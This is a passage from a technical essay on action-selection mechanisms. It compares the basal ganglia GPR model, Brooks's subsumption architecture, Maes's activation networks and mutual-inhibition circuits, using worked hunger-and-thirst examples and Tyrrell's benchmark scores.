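Without dopamine, the model releases no action, even at saliences that would normally be sufficient. This resembles the difficulty in moving that follows the loss of striatal dopamine in Parkinson's disease. At a dopamine level of 0.6, the model partly releases drinking as well, so the selection is distorted.

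### How the thalamic loop produces persistence

The circuit described so far has no hysteresis, so in the two-resource problem it would dither much like an agent that follows the larger need. Prescott and colleagues use an extended version in which the winner receives feedback through the thalamus and motor cortex. This version adds three populations to each channel, all with a threshold of zero.

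| Population and its output | Net input *u* |
|---|---|
| Motor cortex (*M*) | *s* + *V* |
| Thalamus (*V*) | *M* − *O* − 0.125 *R* − 0.4 Σ*R*, summed over the other channels |
| Thalamic reticular nucleus (*R*) | *M* + *V* − 0.2 *O* |

Here *s* is the salience, and the cortical input *c* to the basal ganglia becomes the average of *s* and *M*. When the output for eating falls, the thalamus becomes more active and excites the motor cortex. This raises *c*, which lowers the output further. The reticular nucleus, a group of inhibitory neurons, inhibits the thalamic populations of rival channels about three times as strongly as that of its own channel. With this loop, the outputs in the worked case become 0 for eating, 0.420 for drinking and 0.568 for the rest, so eating is fully released.

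Suppose that the agent has been eating for a while, and the salience of eating has dropped to 0.4 while that of drinking has risen to 0.5. Without the loop, the outputs are 0.193 for eating and 0.097 for drinking, and the agent switches to drinking. With the loop, feedback keeps the motor cortex's eating signal at its maximum of 1, so the basal ganglia receive an input of 0.7 for eating and 0.5 for drinking. The outputs are then 0.027 for eating and 0.219 for drinking, and the agent keeps eating.

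Solving the equations for the switching point shows that an agent eating with a salience of 0.4 switches to drinking when the salience of drinking reaches about 0.58. If the salience of eating is 0.3, it switches at about 0.43. In this range the required lead is roughly proportional to the current salience, as in Ludlow's model of mutual inhibition. If salience is need divided by 50, an agent with hunger at 20 leaves its food when thirst reaches 29. That lead of 9 is enough to keep the needs from rising in the two-resource problem with water three steps away. A different scale would produce a different lead, so the designer's choice of scale also affects how persistent the agent is.

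Prescott and colleagues ran the extended model on 10,000 pairs of saliences, holding one channel's salience constant while raising the other's. Selection was clean in 79% of cases and partial in 17%. Hysteresis was most pronounced at intermediate saliences. When both saliences were above 0.6 and closely matched, the winning channel was only partly released and the competing channel interfered with it.

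### Do the basal ganglia select?

Many basal ganglia output neurons fire more when an animal moves. Prescott and colleagues cite recordings in rats in which 79% of the output neurons that changed with movement increased their firing and 21% decreased it. This is a problem for the simplest version of disinhibition, which predicts only pauses, but the GPR model predicts it. In the worked case without the loop, the average output across the five channels rises from 0.169 to 0.331 when eating is released, because one channel falls and four rise.

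More detailed recordings support the idea that basal ganglia output both releases and suppresses movements. *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements* (Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber, 2025) reports recordings from 646 output neurons in 17 mice that reached for food pellets, pulled them in and handled them. Nearly all the neurons changed their firing during the task, and 60% of those paused in one phase of the movement and fired more in another. In a few connected pairs, a midbrain neuron became active as the output neuron that inhibited it paused. When the researchers forced output neurons to fire after a cue to press a lever, the mice pressed later, and the delay was longer in mice whose neurons fired for longer.

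*Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra* (Yoshida and Hikosaka, 2025) reports the same pattern in monkeys, whose output neurons fired less for movements they made and more for movements they suppressed. The experiments also indicate that excitatory input to these neurons causes the suppression. In the GPR model, this input comes from the subthalamic nucleus, though other regions also send excitatory fibers to the output neurons.

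The preprint *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the output continuously controls the vigor and path of a movement. In mice trained to reach for water, output activity rose with the speed of the reach. Silencing the output neurons for four seconds suppressed reaching, and silencing them for only 12.5 milliseconds could stop a reach already under way. Stimulating them made the movements faster without lowering the success rate.

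The silencing result may be compatible with the GPR model. If every output fell to zero, every gate would open, and the mixture of commands might well ruin a skilled reach. The stimulation result is harder to explain. The model's gates are graded, so output can affect speed, but more output should slow a movement. The result also conflicts with the delayed lever presses that Falasconi and colleagues observed. The tasks and stimulation methods differed, and neither set of experiments shows which difference matters.

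Humphries, who helped extend the GPR model, questions another of its assumptions, that each output channel controls one action. He estimates that the main output nucleus in mice connects to between 13 and 154 times as many neurons as it contains. In his proposal, the inhibition that reaches all these targets is

**f** = **Da**,

where **a** lists the activity of the output neurons and **D** contains the strengths of their connections. The GPR model corresponds to the special case in which each output affects only its own action. When connections overlap, steady output need not inhibit all targets equally, and an increase in one neuron can shape behavior as much as a pause in another.

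Critics have also cited activity in the striatum. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* discusses recordings by Cui and colleagues in which the direct and indirect pathways became active together, up to half a second before a movement. This seems contradictory on the older account, in which the direct pathway promotes movement and the indirect pathway suppresses it. But in the worked case, the winning channel also has both populations active, with *D1* at 0.52 and *D2* at 0.28. The *D2* activity reduces the pallidum's inhibition of the subthalamic nucleus, which then excites the outputs of rival channels more strongly.

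The model fits activity after the start of a sequence less well. *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions* describes earlier findings that the two populations are active together when a sequence begins but largely separate while the animal performs it. In a task with four lever presses, described in *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors*, some direct-pathway neurons stayed active throughout the sequence, while some indirect-pathway neurons fell below their usual activity. With dopamine at 0.2, the model keeps the winner's D2 population active for as long as cortical input exceeds 0.25. It would need input that changes, or additional circuitry, to reproduce the later separation.

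The choice may instead occur upstream of the basal ganglia. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* describes Nambu's hypothesis that the cortex selects a response, inhibits all motor programs through the subthalamic nucleus, and then uses the direct pathway to start the chosen one at the right moment. The difficulty people with Parkinson's disease have in starting movements supports this hypothesis, but doesn't distinguish it from the GPR model, which also fails to release actions when dopamine is low.

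Still others think the basal ganglia train the cortex and then become unnecessary. Prescott and colleagues cite a study in which striatal neurons fired while rats learned to press a lever but stopped once the action was well practised. They suggest that the basal ganglia may have helped assemble the movement into a larger unit, which the basal ganglia could then select as a whole. But *Circuits for State-Dependent Modulation of Locomotion* reports that animals need the motor cortex to learn certain timed skills and later depend on the striatum instead to perform them, so the basal ganglia must do more than temporarily train the cortex for those skills.

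### What carries over to machines

The GPR equations describe a working selector whether or not the brain works this way. Prescott and colleagues have used the circuit to control a small foraging robot. An engineer can borrow self-limiting excitation to handle a growing number of controllers, or feedback to the current winner to prevent dithering, without knowing what the substantia nigra does.

The biological argument for a central arbiter is more vulnerable. If Ruan and Yin are right, the output nuclei partly control movement itself, and their nearest engineering counterpart is a continuous controller that adjusts speed and direction. The overlapping connections that Humphries proposes would allow the output to blend commands as well as choose among them. Either possibility would make selection harder to separate from motor control, and Redgrave and colleagues claimed this separation as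 an advantage of a central design.

Nambu's hypothesis preserves more of the comparison. A controller could still prepare an action and wait for an outside signal to release it, but the arbiter that chose the action would be in the cortex and could be distributed. If the basal ganglia mainly train other circuits, they are more like the process that trains a machine's controllers or adjusts their saliences, and the choice of action at each moment would need a different explanation.

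## Fixed priority and the subsumption architecture

The simplest arbiter is a ranking of controllers that the designer fixes in advance. When two controllers request the body at the same time, the higher-ranked one gets control. Each controller only has to signal whether it is requesting control, yes or no. The arbiter needs no common currency because it never compares the strength of hunger with that of thirst.

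The best-known robot design of this kind is the subsumption architecture of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) builds the ranking into the wiring between controllers, with no central arbiter. Most mobile robots of the time processed information in stages, from sensing through modeling and planning to motor control, and could not move until every stage was built. Brooks divided the work by behavior instead. His lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, and the third explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. He listed five more layers, up to reasoning about how objects behave, but had built only the two lowest layers and part of the third.

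Each layer, together with those below it, forms a complete control system. The builder debugs this system, leaves it unchanged, and adds the next layer on top. The lower layers keep running and receive no information about the layers above them.

### Modules, wires and time constants

A layer consists of small modules. Each module is a finite-state machine, meaning it moves between a few named states according to fixed rules. Depending on its state, a module sends a message, updates a stored value, tests a condition, or waits for a message or the end of a delay. The modules share no memory and don't acknowledge messages. An input line holds only the latest message, so messages often get lost.

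Higher layers intervene through extra wires, which connect at two kinds of junction. In inhibition, a message on the extra wire blocks a module's output for a preset time, called the junction's time constant, and anything the module sends during that time is lost. In suppression, a message on the extra wire replaces the usual messages to a module's input for the length of the time constant. In Brooks's example, commands from the Avoid module suppress the normal commands to the Turn module with a time constant of 20.0.

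| Layer | Modules | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 0: avoid contact | Sonar | Maps nearby obstacles |
| | Collide | Sends a halt signal if something is dead ahead |
| | Feelforce | Treats obstacles as repelling forces and adds them up |
| | Runaway | Commands a move away if the total force is large |
| | Turn, Forward | Drive the robot |
| 1: wander | Wander | Picks a new heading about every ten seconds |
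| | Avoid | Bends a heading away from obstacles |
| 2: explore | Status, Whenlook | Detect that the robot is idle and start a search for a destination |
| | Look, Pathplan, Integrate | Accept a destination, steer toward it and track the distance covered |

When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits Wander, so that the robot stays still during the search, and resets Pathplan and Integrate. A corridor finder, which used sonar because the vision module wasn't ready, selects the most distant point in the room. Look passes this point to Pathplan, which sends Avoid a heading that suppresses any from Wander.

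Avoid treats the heading as an attracting force and adds the repelling force from Feelforce. If the result is large enough, Avoid sends a command to Turn, suppressing Runaway. Turn rotates the robot and hands over to Forward. If someone steps in front of the robot, Collide's signal stops it. Forward then reports the distance covered, and Turn becomes ready for a new command. The person adds to the repelling force, so Avoid's next command takes the robot around them. Pathplan keeps sending headings until Integrate's total shows that the robot is close to its destination, and then wandering resumes.

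Sometimes a sonar error put the destination behind a wall. The robot drove toward the wall until attraction and repulsion nearly canceled. Avoid then stopped issuing commands, and the robot stood still. Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started a new search. This is a release rule for failure, although it responds to the lack of movement rather than the failure.

The ranking has an exception in emergencies, when the lowest layer prevails because no higher layer suppresses Collide's halt signal. Brooks's later paper *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* therefore calls the scheme "almost fixed priority".

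### Ranking hunger and thirst

In the two-resource problem, suppose the designer puts a drinking layer above an eating layer. The drinking layer sends commands whenever thirst is at least 12, and the eating layer sends them all the time. As before, the agent starts at its food with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9.

Three bites later thirst reaches 12, and the agent leaves for the water. It arrives with hunger at 7 and thirst at 15. Two drinks bring thirst down to 11, the drinking layer stops sending, and the agent sets off for its food. After one step thirst is back at 12 and the agent turns around. From then on it repeatedly takes one step away from the water, takes one step back, and drinks once. Thirst never rises above 13, but hunger goes up by 3 each cycle until the agent starves. A different trigger wouldn't prevent this, because drinking always stops with thirst 1 or 2 below the trigger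 and the walk to the food adds 3.

The cause differs from that of the dithering described earlier, in which two needs kept overtaking each other, because here the size of the hunger has no effect. A ranking prevents closely matched controllers from alternating while both are active, but the higher one can still switch on and off repeatedly as its input crosses its trigger level. Sensor noise adds to this switching. If the thirst reading is sometimes off by 1, an agent at its food with a true thirst of 11 may leave after one reading and turn back after the next.

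The time constants can prevent this. Brooks valued them because a higher layer's suppression lapses if it fails to produce commands in time, and the robot then falls back on the layers below. The same delay also gives the agent some persistence. Suppose each drinking command suppresses eating for five steps, and the agent continues with the last command it received. The last command now comes when thirst is 13, and the agent drinks until thirst is 3. It reaches the food with thirst at 6 and has time for six bites before thirst triggers the drinking layer again. Each cycle has six bites and six drinks, the break-even number, and hunger stops rising.

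With a time constant of four steps, the agent takes four bites and five drinks per cycle, and its hunger rises by 3. With six steps, it takes eight bites and seven drinks, and its hunger falls by 3. The ranking protects the need in the higher layer, but whether the other need is met depends on the time constant.

This persistence is crude because the clock runs regardless of what the agent has achieved. One false reading at the food commits the agent to five steps of the drinking behavior, enough for the whole walk and two unnecessary drinks. Like the agent at the empty dish, it will also wait forever at a dry water source unless something like Whenlook detects the lack of progress.

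Fixed priority handles danger well because an escape layer at the top can interrupt feeding without an amplified signal. The signal would have to be amplified if a new behaviour could take over only by beating the current one by a margin.

### The rat's defense system

*Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems* (Prescott and Redgrave, 1996) compares the subsumption architecture with the neural systems that protect a rat from harm. At the lowest level, circuits in the spinal cord and hindbrain withdraw a paw from something hot or close the eye against a puff of air. Midbrain systems respond to threats before contact, making the rat freeze when a threat is far away, flee at intermediate distances and attack at close range. Above them, the amygdala learns that a neutral signal, such as a light that has come before a shock, predicts harm, and triggers the same defensive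 reactions in response to that signal.

The frontal cortex can suppress what the amygdala has learned. Prescott and Redgrave cite experiments by Joseph LeDoux in which animals learned to fear a tone paired with a shock. The animals then heard the tone without the shock until, over several weeks, the fear disappeared. When LeDoux damaged part of the frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength on the first trial. The amygdala, the lower layer, had kept its response, much as Runaway keeps issuing commands while Avoid suppresses them.

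This kind of suppression is continuous rather than timed. Prescott and Redgrave note that Brooks also replaced time-outs with continuous inhibition in 1989. That makes the robot more like the rat, but it also removes the accidental persistence, because the lower layer regains control as soon as the higher one stops. The thirsty agent would again need a latch or something similar.

The comparison also holds when damage removes the upper layers. *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) reviews studies of cats and rats without a cerebral cortex. These animals still search for food, eat enough to maintain their weight, and fight or flee when attacked, though clumsily. Animals that have lost most of the forebrain can no longer produce complete behaviors, but they can still stand, walk and groom.

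The match is looser in other respects. The rat's higher levels combine sight and sound, whereas Brooks preferred to keep the senses separate. Fear can amplify a startle reflex without replacing it. Evolution has reorganized old parts of the brain as well as adding new ones, whereas a designer following Brooks's method never changes a finished layer.

### Why add a switch?

Prescott and colleagues argued in the 1999 paper that vertebrates supplement layered control with a specialized switch, the basal ganglia, and suggested that layered robots might benefit from such a switch too. A fixed order may suit the defense system, where the higher levels refine what the lower ones do. But feeding and drinking don't refine each other, and which should come first changes from hour to hour.

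Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2005), in *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem?*, quantify the argument from wiring. If each of *n* controllers inhibits all the others, they need *n*(*n* − 1) links, while a central selector needs 2*n*. For ten controllers that is 90 links against 20, and adding an eleventh takes 20 more links with mutual inhibition but only 2 with a central selector.

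This argument counts against mutual inhibition but not against subsumption. In the simplest ranking, each layer suppresses the combined output of all the layers below it, so ten layers need only nine suppressing links. The case for adding a switch to a layered robot therefore rests on flexibility. The GPR model lets the order of priority change with salience, but it requires a common currency for comparing actions, which a fixed ranking does not need.

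Some action selection must happen in the brainstem, outside the basal ganglia, because rats with the forebrain disconnected still groom, walk, feed and defend themselves. Humphries and colleagues tested a 1969 model of the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the brainstem's core, as a possible lower-level selector. The model failed to settle on a behavior within the expected 30 time steps in about 15% of 10,000 simulated runs. Some versions still kept a robot operating in a survival task, depending on how the sensory inputs were connected.

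### Criticism and Brooks's replies

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone made the sharpest practical criticism in 1991, after trying to build controllers with the architecture. Gat quotes their findings at length in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). Their main complaint was that the layers aren't independent. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behavior or to the vehicle can force a redesign of the whole controller. In Brooks's own robot, for example, Avoid, in the wandering layer, uses the force that Feelforce calculates in the layer below, so a builder who rescaled that force would also have to adjust Avoid.

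Hartley and Pipitone also found that calling one behavior "higher" than another was sometimes completely artificial, and that the lower one should sometimes win. Brooks could make an exception for a halt signal, but every exception makes the order harder to follow. No fixed order works for eating and drinking, since each should win some of the time.

Brooks proposed to reduce or eliminate direct communication between modules and let them "communicate through the world", each responding to changes that the others caused. His colleague Jonathan Connell built a version in which behaviors exchanged no internal messages. Hartley and Pipitone found the approach useful only in a few cases, because very similar states of the world can require different actions depending on the context. For example, when an agent is halfway between its food and its water, its surroundings don't show which way it was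 going.

The informal 1995 note *Goals, Competences, Action Patterns, Behavior-Based AI* makes a related complaint, that the agent's current goal changes as fast as its environment. This is less true of Brooks's exploring layer, where Pathplan stores a destination and keeps it through detours. The architecture allows such persistence, but the designer has to build it into each layer separately.

In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks acknowledged much of the problem. He required coherence, meaning that a robot shouldn't switch rapidly between inconsistent behaviors or run two that ruin each other. He conceded that no theory connected this requirement with the choice between fixed and changeable priorities. He also conceded that nobody knew how well such systems would scale or could predict the conflicts that would arise from combining behaviors. His practical answer was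 the Behavior Language, a programming language in which the activation of behaviors could vary, though its programs still compiled into subsumption networks with fixed priorities. He and Paul Viola also added artificial "hormones", modeled on those of lobsters, that changed how strongly a robot responded to its sensors.

Gat, who had developed a competing architecture, thought subsumption had reached its limit with Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans from offices but was never recorded completing a run without a mistake. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, also had layers, but their upper layers gave the lower ones advice or input instead of overriding their results. They fetched small objects in dozens of trials without failing. Gat acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because Herbert had the harder task of finding its cans by vision. Tooth and Rocky III couldn't change tasks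 without a new program. Several groups solved that problem by placing a sequencer between the fast reactive controllers and a slow planner. The sequencer chooses which behavior runs, taking over some of the selection that the wiring did in Brooks's design.

Fixed ranking remains useful where the order is obvious. In the widely used Robot Operating System, the package twist_mux gives each source of driving commands a priority and a time-out. A joystick can outrank the navigation software, which regains control once the joystick has sent no commands for the length of its time-out. Behavior trees extend this priority ordering to larger sets of behaviors.

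## Activation spreading among behaviors

With a fixed ranking, the designer decides in advance which behavior wins. Pattie Maes, also at MIT, wanted the order to come from the behaviors themselves. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) describes a network in which behaviors pass activation to one another until one has enough to run. The network has no planner, but it is meant to account for the next few steps and still react quickly.

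### Modules, links and one update cycle

Maes calls her controllers competence modules. Each has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, an add list of conditions it makes true and a delete list of conditions it makes false. In *Adaptive Action Selection*, Maes (1991) gives the example of a robot that sands boards. The module for picking up a board needs a board within reach and an empty hand. It adds "board in hand" and deletes the two conditions it needed.

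These lists determine the links. Sanding needs a board in the hand, so picking up the board is a predecessor of sanding, and sanding is a successor of picking up. Putting the board down would undo that condition, so it is a conflicter of sanding. The predecessor and successor links carry activation only while the hand is empty, and the conflicter link carries inhibition only while the hand holds a board.

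One cycle of the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Activation enters from outside. Each condition that is currently true adds an amount *φ* to the modules that need it. Each goal adds *γ* times its strength to the modules that would achieve it. Each protected goal, meaning one already achieved, removes *δ* times its strength from the modules that would undo it.
2. Modules spread activation. A module that can run passes a fraction *φ*/*γ* of its activation to its successors. A module that cannot run passes its full amount to its predecessors. Every module takes a fraction *δ*/*γ* of its own activation away from its conflicters.
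3. The algorithm scales all activations by a common factor so that their mean is *π*.
4. Among the modules whose conditions all hold and whose activation exceeds a threshold *θ*, the one with the highest activation runs. Its activation then drops to zero.
5. If no module qualifies, the threshold falls by 10% and the cycle repeats.

The original rules also divide most contributions twice, once by the number of modules that share the condition or effect and once by the length of the receiving module's list, and these divisions turned out to be very important.

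The five parameters shape the agent's behavior. Raising *γ* makes it more goal-driven, and raising *φ* makes it respond more to the current situation. When *δ* is above *γ*, the agent gives more weight to protecting achieved goals than to reaching new ones. A high *θ* allows more cycles before a choice, which slows the choice but lets activation arrive from further along a chain of modules. A high *π* preserves more of the old pattern of activation, which Maes describes as a bias toward the ongoing plan.

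### Four modules for eating and drinking

The two-resource problem needs only four modules.

| Module | Condition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to food | Food at a distance | At food | At water |
| Eat | At food | Less hunger | Nothing |
| Walk to water | Water at a distance | At water | At food |
| Drink | At water | Less thirst | Nothing |

No two modules share a condition or an effect, so all the divisors are 1. Let *γ* and *π* be 10, *φ* and *δ* 5, and *θ* 12. If each goal's strength is its need divided by 10, the goal adds activation equal to the need. The agent is at its food and is hungrier this time, with hunger at 14 and thirst at 9. An agent that always served the larger need would take two bites and leave.

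All activations start at zero. Eat receives 5 because the agent is at its food and 14 from hunger, for a total of 19. Drink receives 9 from thirst, and Walk to water receives 5 because water is at a distance. Scaling raises the sum from 33 to 40, which gives Eat 23.0, Drink 10.9 and Walk to water 6.1. Eat exceeds the threshold and runs, and its activation drops to zero.

Hunger is now 12 and thirst 10. Eat gets 5 + 12 = 17. Walk to water still has 6.1 and gains 5 from the water at a distance and 10.9 from Drink, which cannot run yet, for a total of 22.0. Eat does not reduce this total through its conflicter link, as it normally would, because it has just lost all its activation. After scaling, Walk to water has 14.0 and Eat has 10.8, so the agent leaves after one bite, while still hungrier than thirsty.

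A higher threshold gives Eat time to recover. With *θ* at 16, the second decision takes three cycles.

| Cycle | Threshold | Eat | Walk to water | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.3 |

Drink has the most activation throughout, but it cannot run while the agent is at the food. In the third cycle, Eat passes the threshold and the agent takes its second bite.

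The network does produce some persistence on the way to a goal. In the earlier example with a threshold of 12, the agent that left early has a hunger of 13 and a thirst of 11 after one step. An agent serving the larger need would turn around, but this one keeps walking because Drink still has activation from earlier cycles and passes it to Walk to water. The activation of Walk to water drops to zero after every step, while Walk to food has not run and keeps the activation it receives from Eat, so the agent turns back after the second step.

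Raising *π* doesn't keep the agent eating once it reaches the food, because only the modules that did not run keep their activation from one decision to the next. In the second decision, Walk to water leads Eat by 38.9 to 17.0 before scaling when *π* is 20, compared with 22.0 to 17.0 when *π* is 10. The bias toward the past therefore favors a plan the agent has been preparing over the act it is repeating.

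### Tyrrell's comparison

Tyrrell's *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993) tested Maes's network against four other mechanisms. His simulated animal had to find food and water, control its temperature, stay clean, avoid two kinds of predator and other hazards, sleep in its den at night, and court and mate. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* explains that the animal usually misperceived anything not right next to it, unless it spent time looking around in the open, where predators could see it.

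The score was the number of times the animal mated before it died. Tyrrell ran each mechanism about 1,650 times in each of four versions of the environment. Three of these changed the rules for perception, navigation or motor control, to check that no mechanism did well only under one set of assumptions. Tyrrell needed this many runs because luck strongly affected the score. In the standard environment, the drives mechanism had a mean score of 6.44 and a standard deviation almost as large.

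The drives mechanism gives each need a strength and chooses an action for the strongest need alone. The hierarchical decision structure picks one winner at every level, as in Tinbergen's hierarchy. Konrad Lorenz's model treats motivation as water in a reservoir, which fills at a rate set by the need and drains when the animal acts. The fifth mechanism is a free-flow hierarchy, which combines preferences based on all the needs before choosing an action. Tyrrell developed it from work by the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton.

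| Mechanism | Standard | Perception changed | Navigation changed | Motor control changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

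On average, simulated animals controlled by the free-flow hierarchy mated 33 times as often as those controlled by Maes's network. The hierarchy's lead over the drives mechanism was much smaller and nearly vanished when perception was worse.

Tyrrell regarded the scores as fairly weak evidence. He tuned every mechanism by hand for about the same length of time and repaired it where a modest change was enough. In the first version of the eventual winner, the animal never stopped walking and scored zero, so Tyrrell reduced the weight of actions whose benefits were distant or uncertain and changed how preferences added up. He did not redesign the core of Maes's network, so part of the gap in scores reflects how much repair each design allowed.

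He put more trust in the gross failures he could trace to a cause, and several of them concern persistence. The first drives mechanism ignored what the animal could see. It dithered, and it often abandoned a sequence such as approaching and courting a mate. Tyrrell changed the strength of the drive for water to

0.95 × (deficit + deficit × water stimulus),

where the stimulus measures how strongly the animal perceives or remembers water. He gave the other drives similar terms. A drive then grows as the animal gets closer to what it needs, and the dithering stopped.

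In the first version of Lorenz's model, one bite emptied the reservoir for food and the animal switched immediately to another behavior, much as Maes's reset sends the agent away from its dish. Tyrrell then let each bite drain only part of the reservoir. This made the animal more single-minded than under any other mechanism, but it mated less than half as often as the animal controlled by drives. Need controlled only how fast the reservoir filled, so its level drifted away from the actual deficit and the animal often persisted with the wrong behavior.

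### Why Maes's network failed the test

Tyrrell built four versions of the network. The first used Maes's division rules as published. Modules such as cleaning, which shared a source of activation with many others, got so little activation that they never ran, while drinking ran too often. He then stopped dividing activation by the number of modules sharing a source. Dividing by list length still penalized modules that served several goals, so he removed that division for inputs from goals and along predecessor links. After that, modules with many such inputs, such as approaching food, were nearly always selected.

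No rule could work in every case, because a module receives only amounts of activation, with no record of which goal they came from. Goals feed only the acts that satisfy them, such as eating, and those acts pass activation back to the preparatory ones. Suppose that eating grain, eating fruit and catching prey each pass 12 units back to approaching food. The right total is 12, because all three serve the same hunger. If exploring receives 12 units each from hunger, thirst and the urge to mate, the right total is 36. Tyrrell's fourth version averaged the divided and undivided values, which is wrong in both cases but less badly.

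Even then, the animal often walked toward water when it could have eaten on the spot. This happened because an act that cannot run yet sends activation back to its preparatory act, which sends some forward again, forming a feedback loop. An act that is ready to run has no such loop. In a simple case with two equal goals, Tyrrell showed that the preparatory act overtakes the ready one within five cycles, whatever the parameters.

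The same thing happens in the four-module network when the agent is at its food, with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9, and *δ* is set to zero so that nothing inhibits walking away. Eat leads by 20.7 to 6.9 in the first cycle, but Walk to water overtakes it in the fourth. If the cycles continue, the activations settle at 12.1 for Eat and 14.7 for Walk to water.

With *δ* back at 5, Eat inhibits Walk to water and settles ahead of it, at 14.4 to 11.5. This suggests that some of the failure came from how Tyrrell filled in the lists. No module in his published network deletes "food in square" or "water in square", so Eat had no conflicter link to stop the animal walking off. Tyrrell tried other lists and settings, but the problem remained, and a conflicter link would not have solved the dilemma over division.

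He also objected that the network's sensors are binary, so a rich food source counts the same as a poor one once both pass the detection threshold. Tyrrell (1994) published the criticism in a journal article, *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*.

### Tuning, repairs and Blumberg's fatigue

Maes had already found the parameters hard to set by hand, partly because changing one altered the effect of the others. Networks could also deadlock, with no module gaining enough activation to run, or loop through the same modules without making progress. Her remedy was a second network of the same type that monitored and adjusted the first. One of its nine modules raised *π* when the agent jumped from one goal to another without good reason, for instance when both goals were equally far away.

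In her experiments, the monitoring network started from random parameters and soon stopped making corrections. This was a lenient test, because the network's own criteria defined what counted as a mistake. The result also doesn't answer Tyrrell, who tried many parameter settings and found none that removed the faults. Where the winner's reset causes the jumping, as it does at the agent's dish, raising *π* makes the jumping worse.

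Later revisions reduced the number of parameters and assigned a likelihood to each effect, so a module no longer had to count as either achieving a goal or not. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* allows a behavior to be another network, so the designer can add the hierarchy that Tyrrell thought was missing. The original scheme is also still used in software. Unicamp's *The Behavior Model Trail*, a tutorial for an agent toolkit, teaches it with the same lists and links, and with one behavior active at a time.

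Bruce Blumberg, a student of Maes, went back to ethology instead. His *Action-Selection in Hamsterdam* (1994) describes a selector for animated animals, and he later used the approach for Silas, a virtual dog that interacted with people. Related behaviors form groups in a loose hierarchy, and the behaviors within each group compete through the kind of mutual inhibition Ludlow had proposed. Stronger inhibition makes the animal more persistent, so the designer can adjust persistence directly.

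With strong inhibition alone, an animal would stay stuck at an activity that isn't working, so Blumberg added fatigue. Each behavior has a level of interest that multiplies its support, falls while the behavior is active and recovers while it is not. A simple version gets the agent away from the empty dish. Suppose hunger is 15, thirst is 14 and the agent leaves only when thirst exceeds 1.5 times the support for eating. If each attempted bite raises both needs by 1 and cuts interest in eating by 10%, then after five attempts the support for eating is 0.59 × 20 = 11.8. Thirst is now 19, which exceeds 1.5 × 11.8 = 17.7, so the agent goes to the water.

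Interest also falls during a successful meal, so fatigue shortens useful bouts too. The designer has to choose a fatigue rate slow enough to allow a full meal but fast enough to limit the time wasted at an empty dish. Fatigue also lets low-priority behaviors such as grooming run occasionally without a special rule.

### Selection with and without a separate selector

The GPR model of the basal ganglia calculates saliences separately from the competition between them. In Maes's network, the same activation reflects how useful a module is, how close it is to being able to run and how it is doing in the competition. This lets thirst start the agent walking without a planner, but it also makes mistakes hard to trace. Tyrrell had to rebuild the network several times to find out why eating lost, whereas someone working with the GPR model could check the saliences first and the competition afterward.

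The network is also not fully distributed. Scaling the activations requires their sum over all modules, and the final step compares every module that can run with one shared threshold. The monitoring network adds more central control, which Maes says is needed because no single module can detect that the whole network is stuck. The GPR model also relies on a sum over all competitors.

The extended GPR model strengthens the selected action, while Maes's algorithm sets the selected action's activation to zero. If Eat kept its activation in the example with a threshold of 12, the agent would take five bites instead of one and leave with hunger at 4 and thirst at 14. Five bites is one fewer than the break-even bout when water is three steps away.

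The reset does help when an act fails. If the agent starts at an empty dish with hunger at 15 and thirst at 14, and its sensors still register food, it leaves after one failed bite. Without the reset it would stay longer, and a designer would need another way to end the attempt, such as Blumberg's fatigue or a separate signal that the act is failing.

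## Winner-take-all competition and hysteresis

Unlike Maes's network, a circuit based on mutual inhibition keeps salience separate from the competition. Each controller gets its salience from outside, and the controllers then suppress one another directly. A model with two controllers is enough to show how this produces a choice and why the choice tends to last.

### Two units that inhibit each other

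Let one unit stand for eating and the other for drinking. Each has an activation *x* and an output *y*, which equals *x* when *x* is positive and is zero otherwise. A unit receives its salience *s*, excites itself with weight *α* and inhibits its rival with weight *β*:

d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + *s*₁ + *α* *y*₁ − *β* *y*₂
d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂ + *s*₂ + *α* *y*₂ − *β* *y*₁.

Time is in units of the time constant, which sets how quickly a unit responds to its input. The weight *α* must stay below 1, or a unit would drive its own activity up without limit.

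While both units are active, subtracting the second equation from the first gives the behavior of the difference *D* between them:

d*D*/d*t* = (*α* + *β* − 1) *D* + *s*₁ − *s*₂.

If *α* + *β* is less than 1, the first term limits the difference between the units' outputs. With *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.4, and inputs of 10 for hunger and 9 for thirst, the outputs settle at 15.6 and 5.6. The difference has grown from 1 to 10, but both units are still active, so the circuit hasn't selected either one. If *α* + *β* is greater than 1, any difference keeps growing until one unit's output reaches zero.

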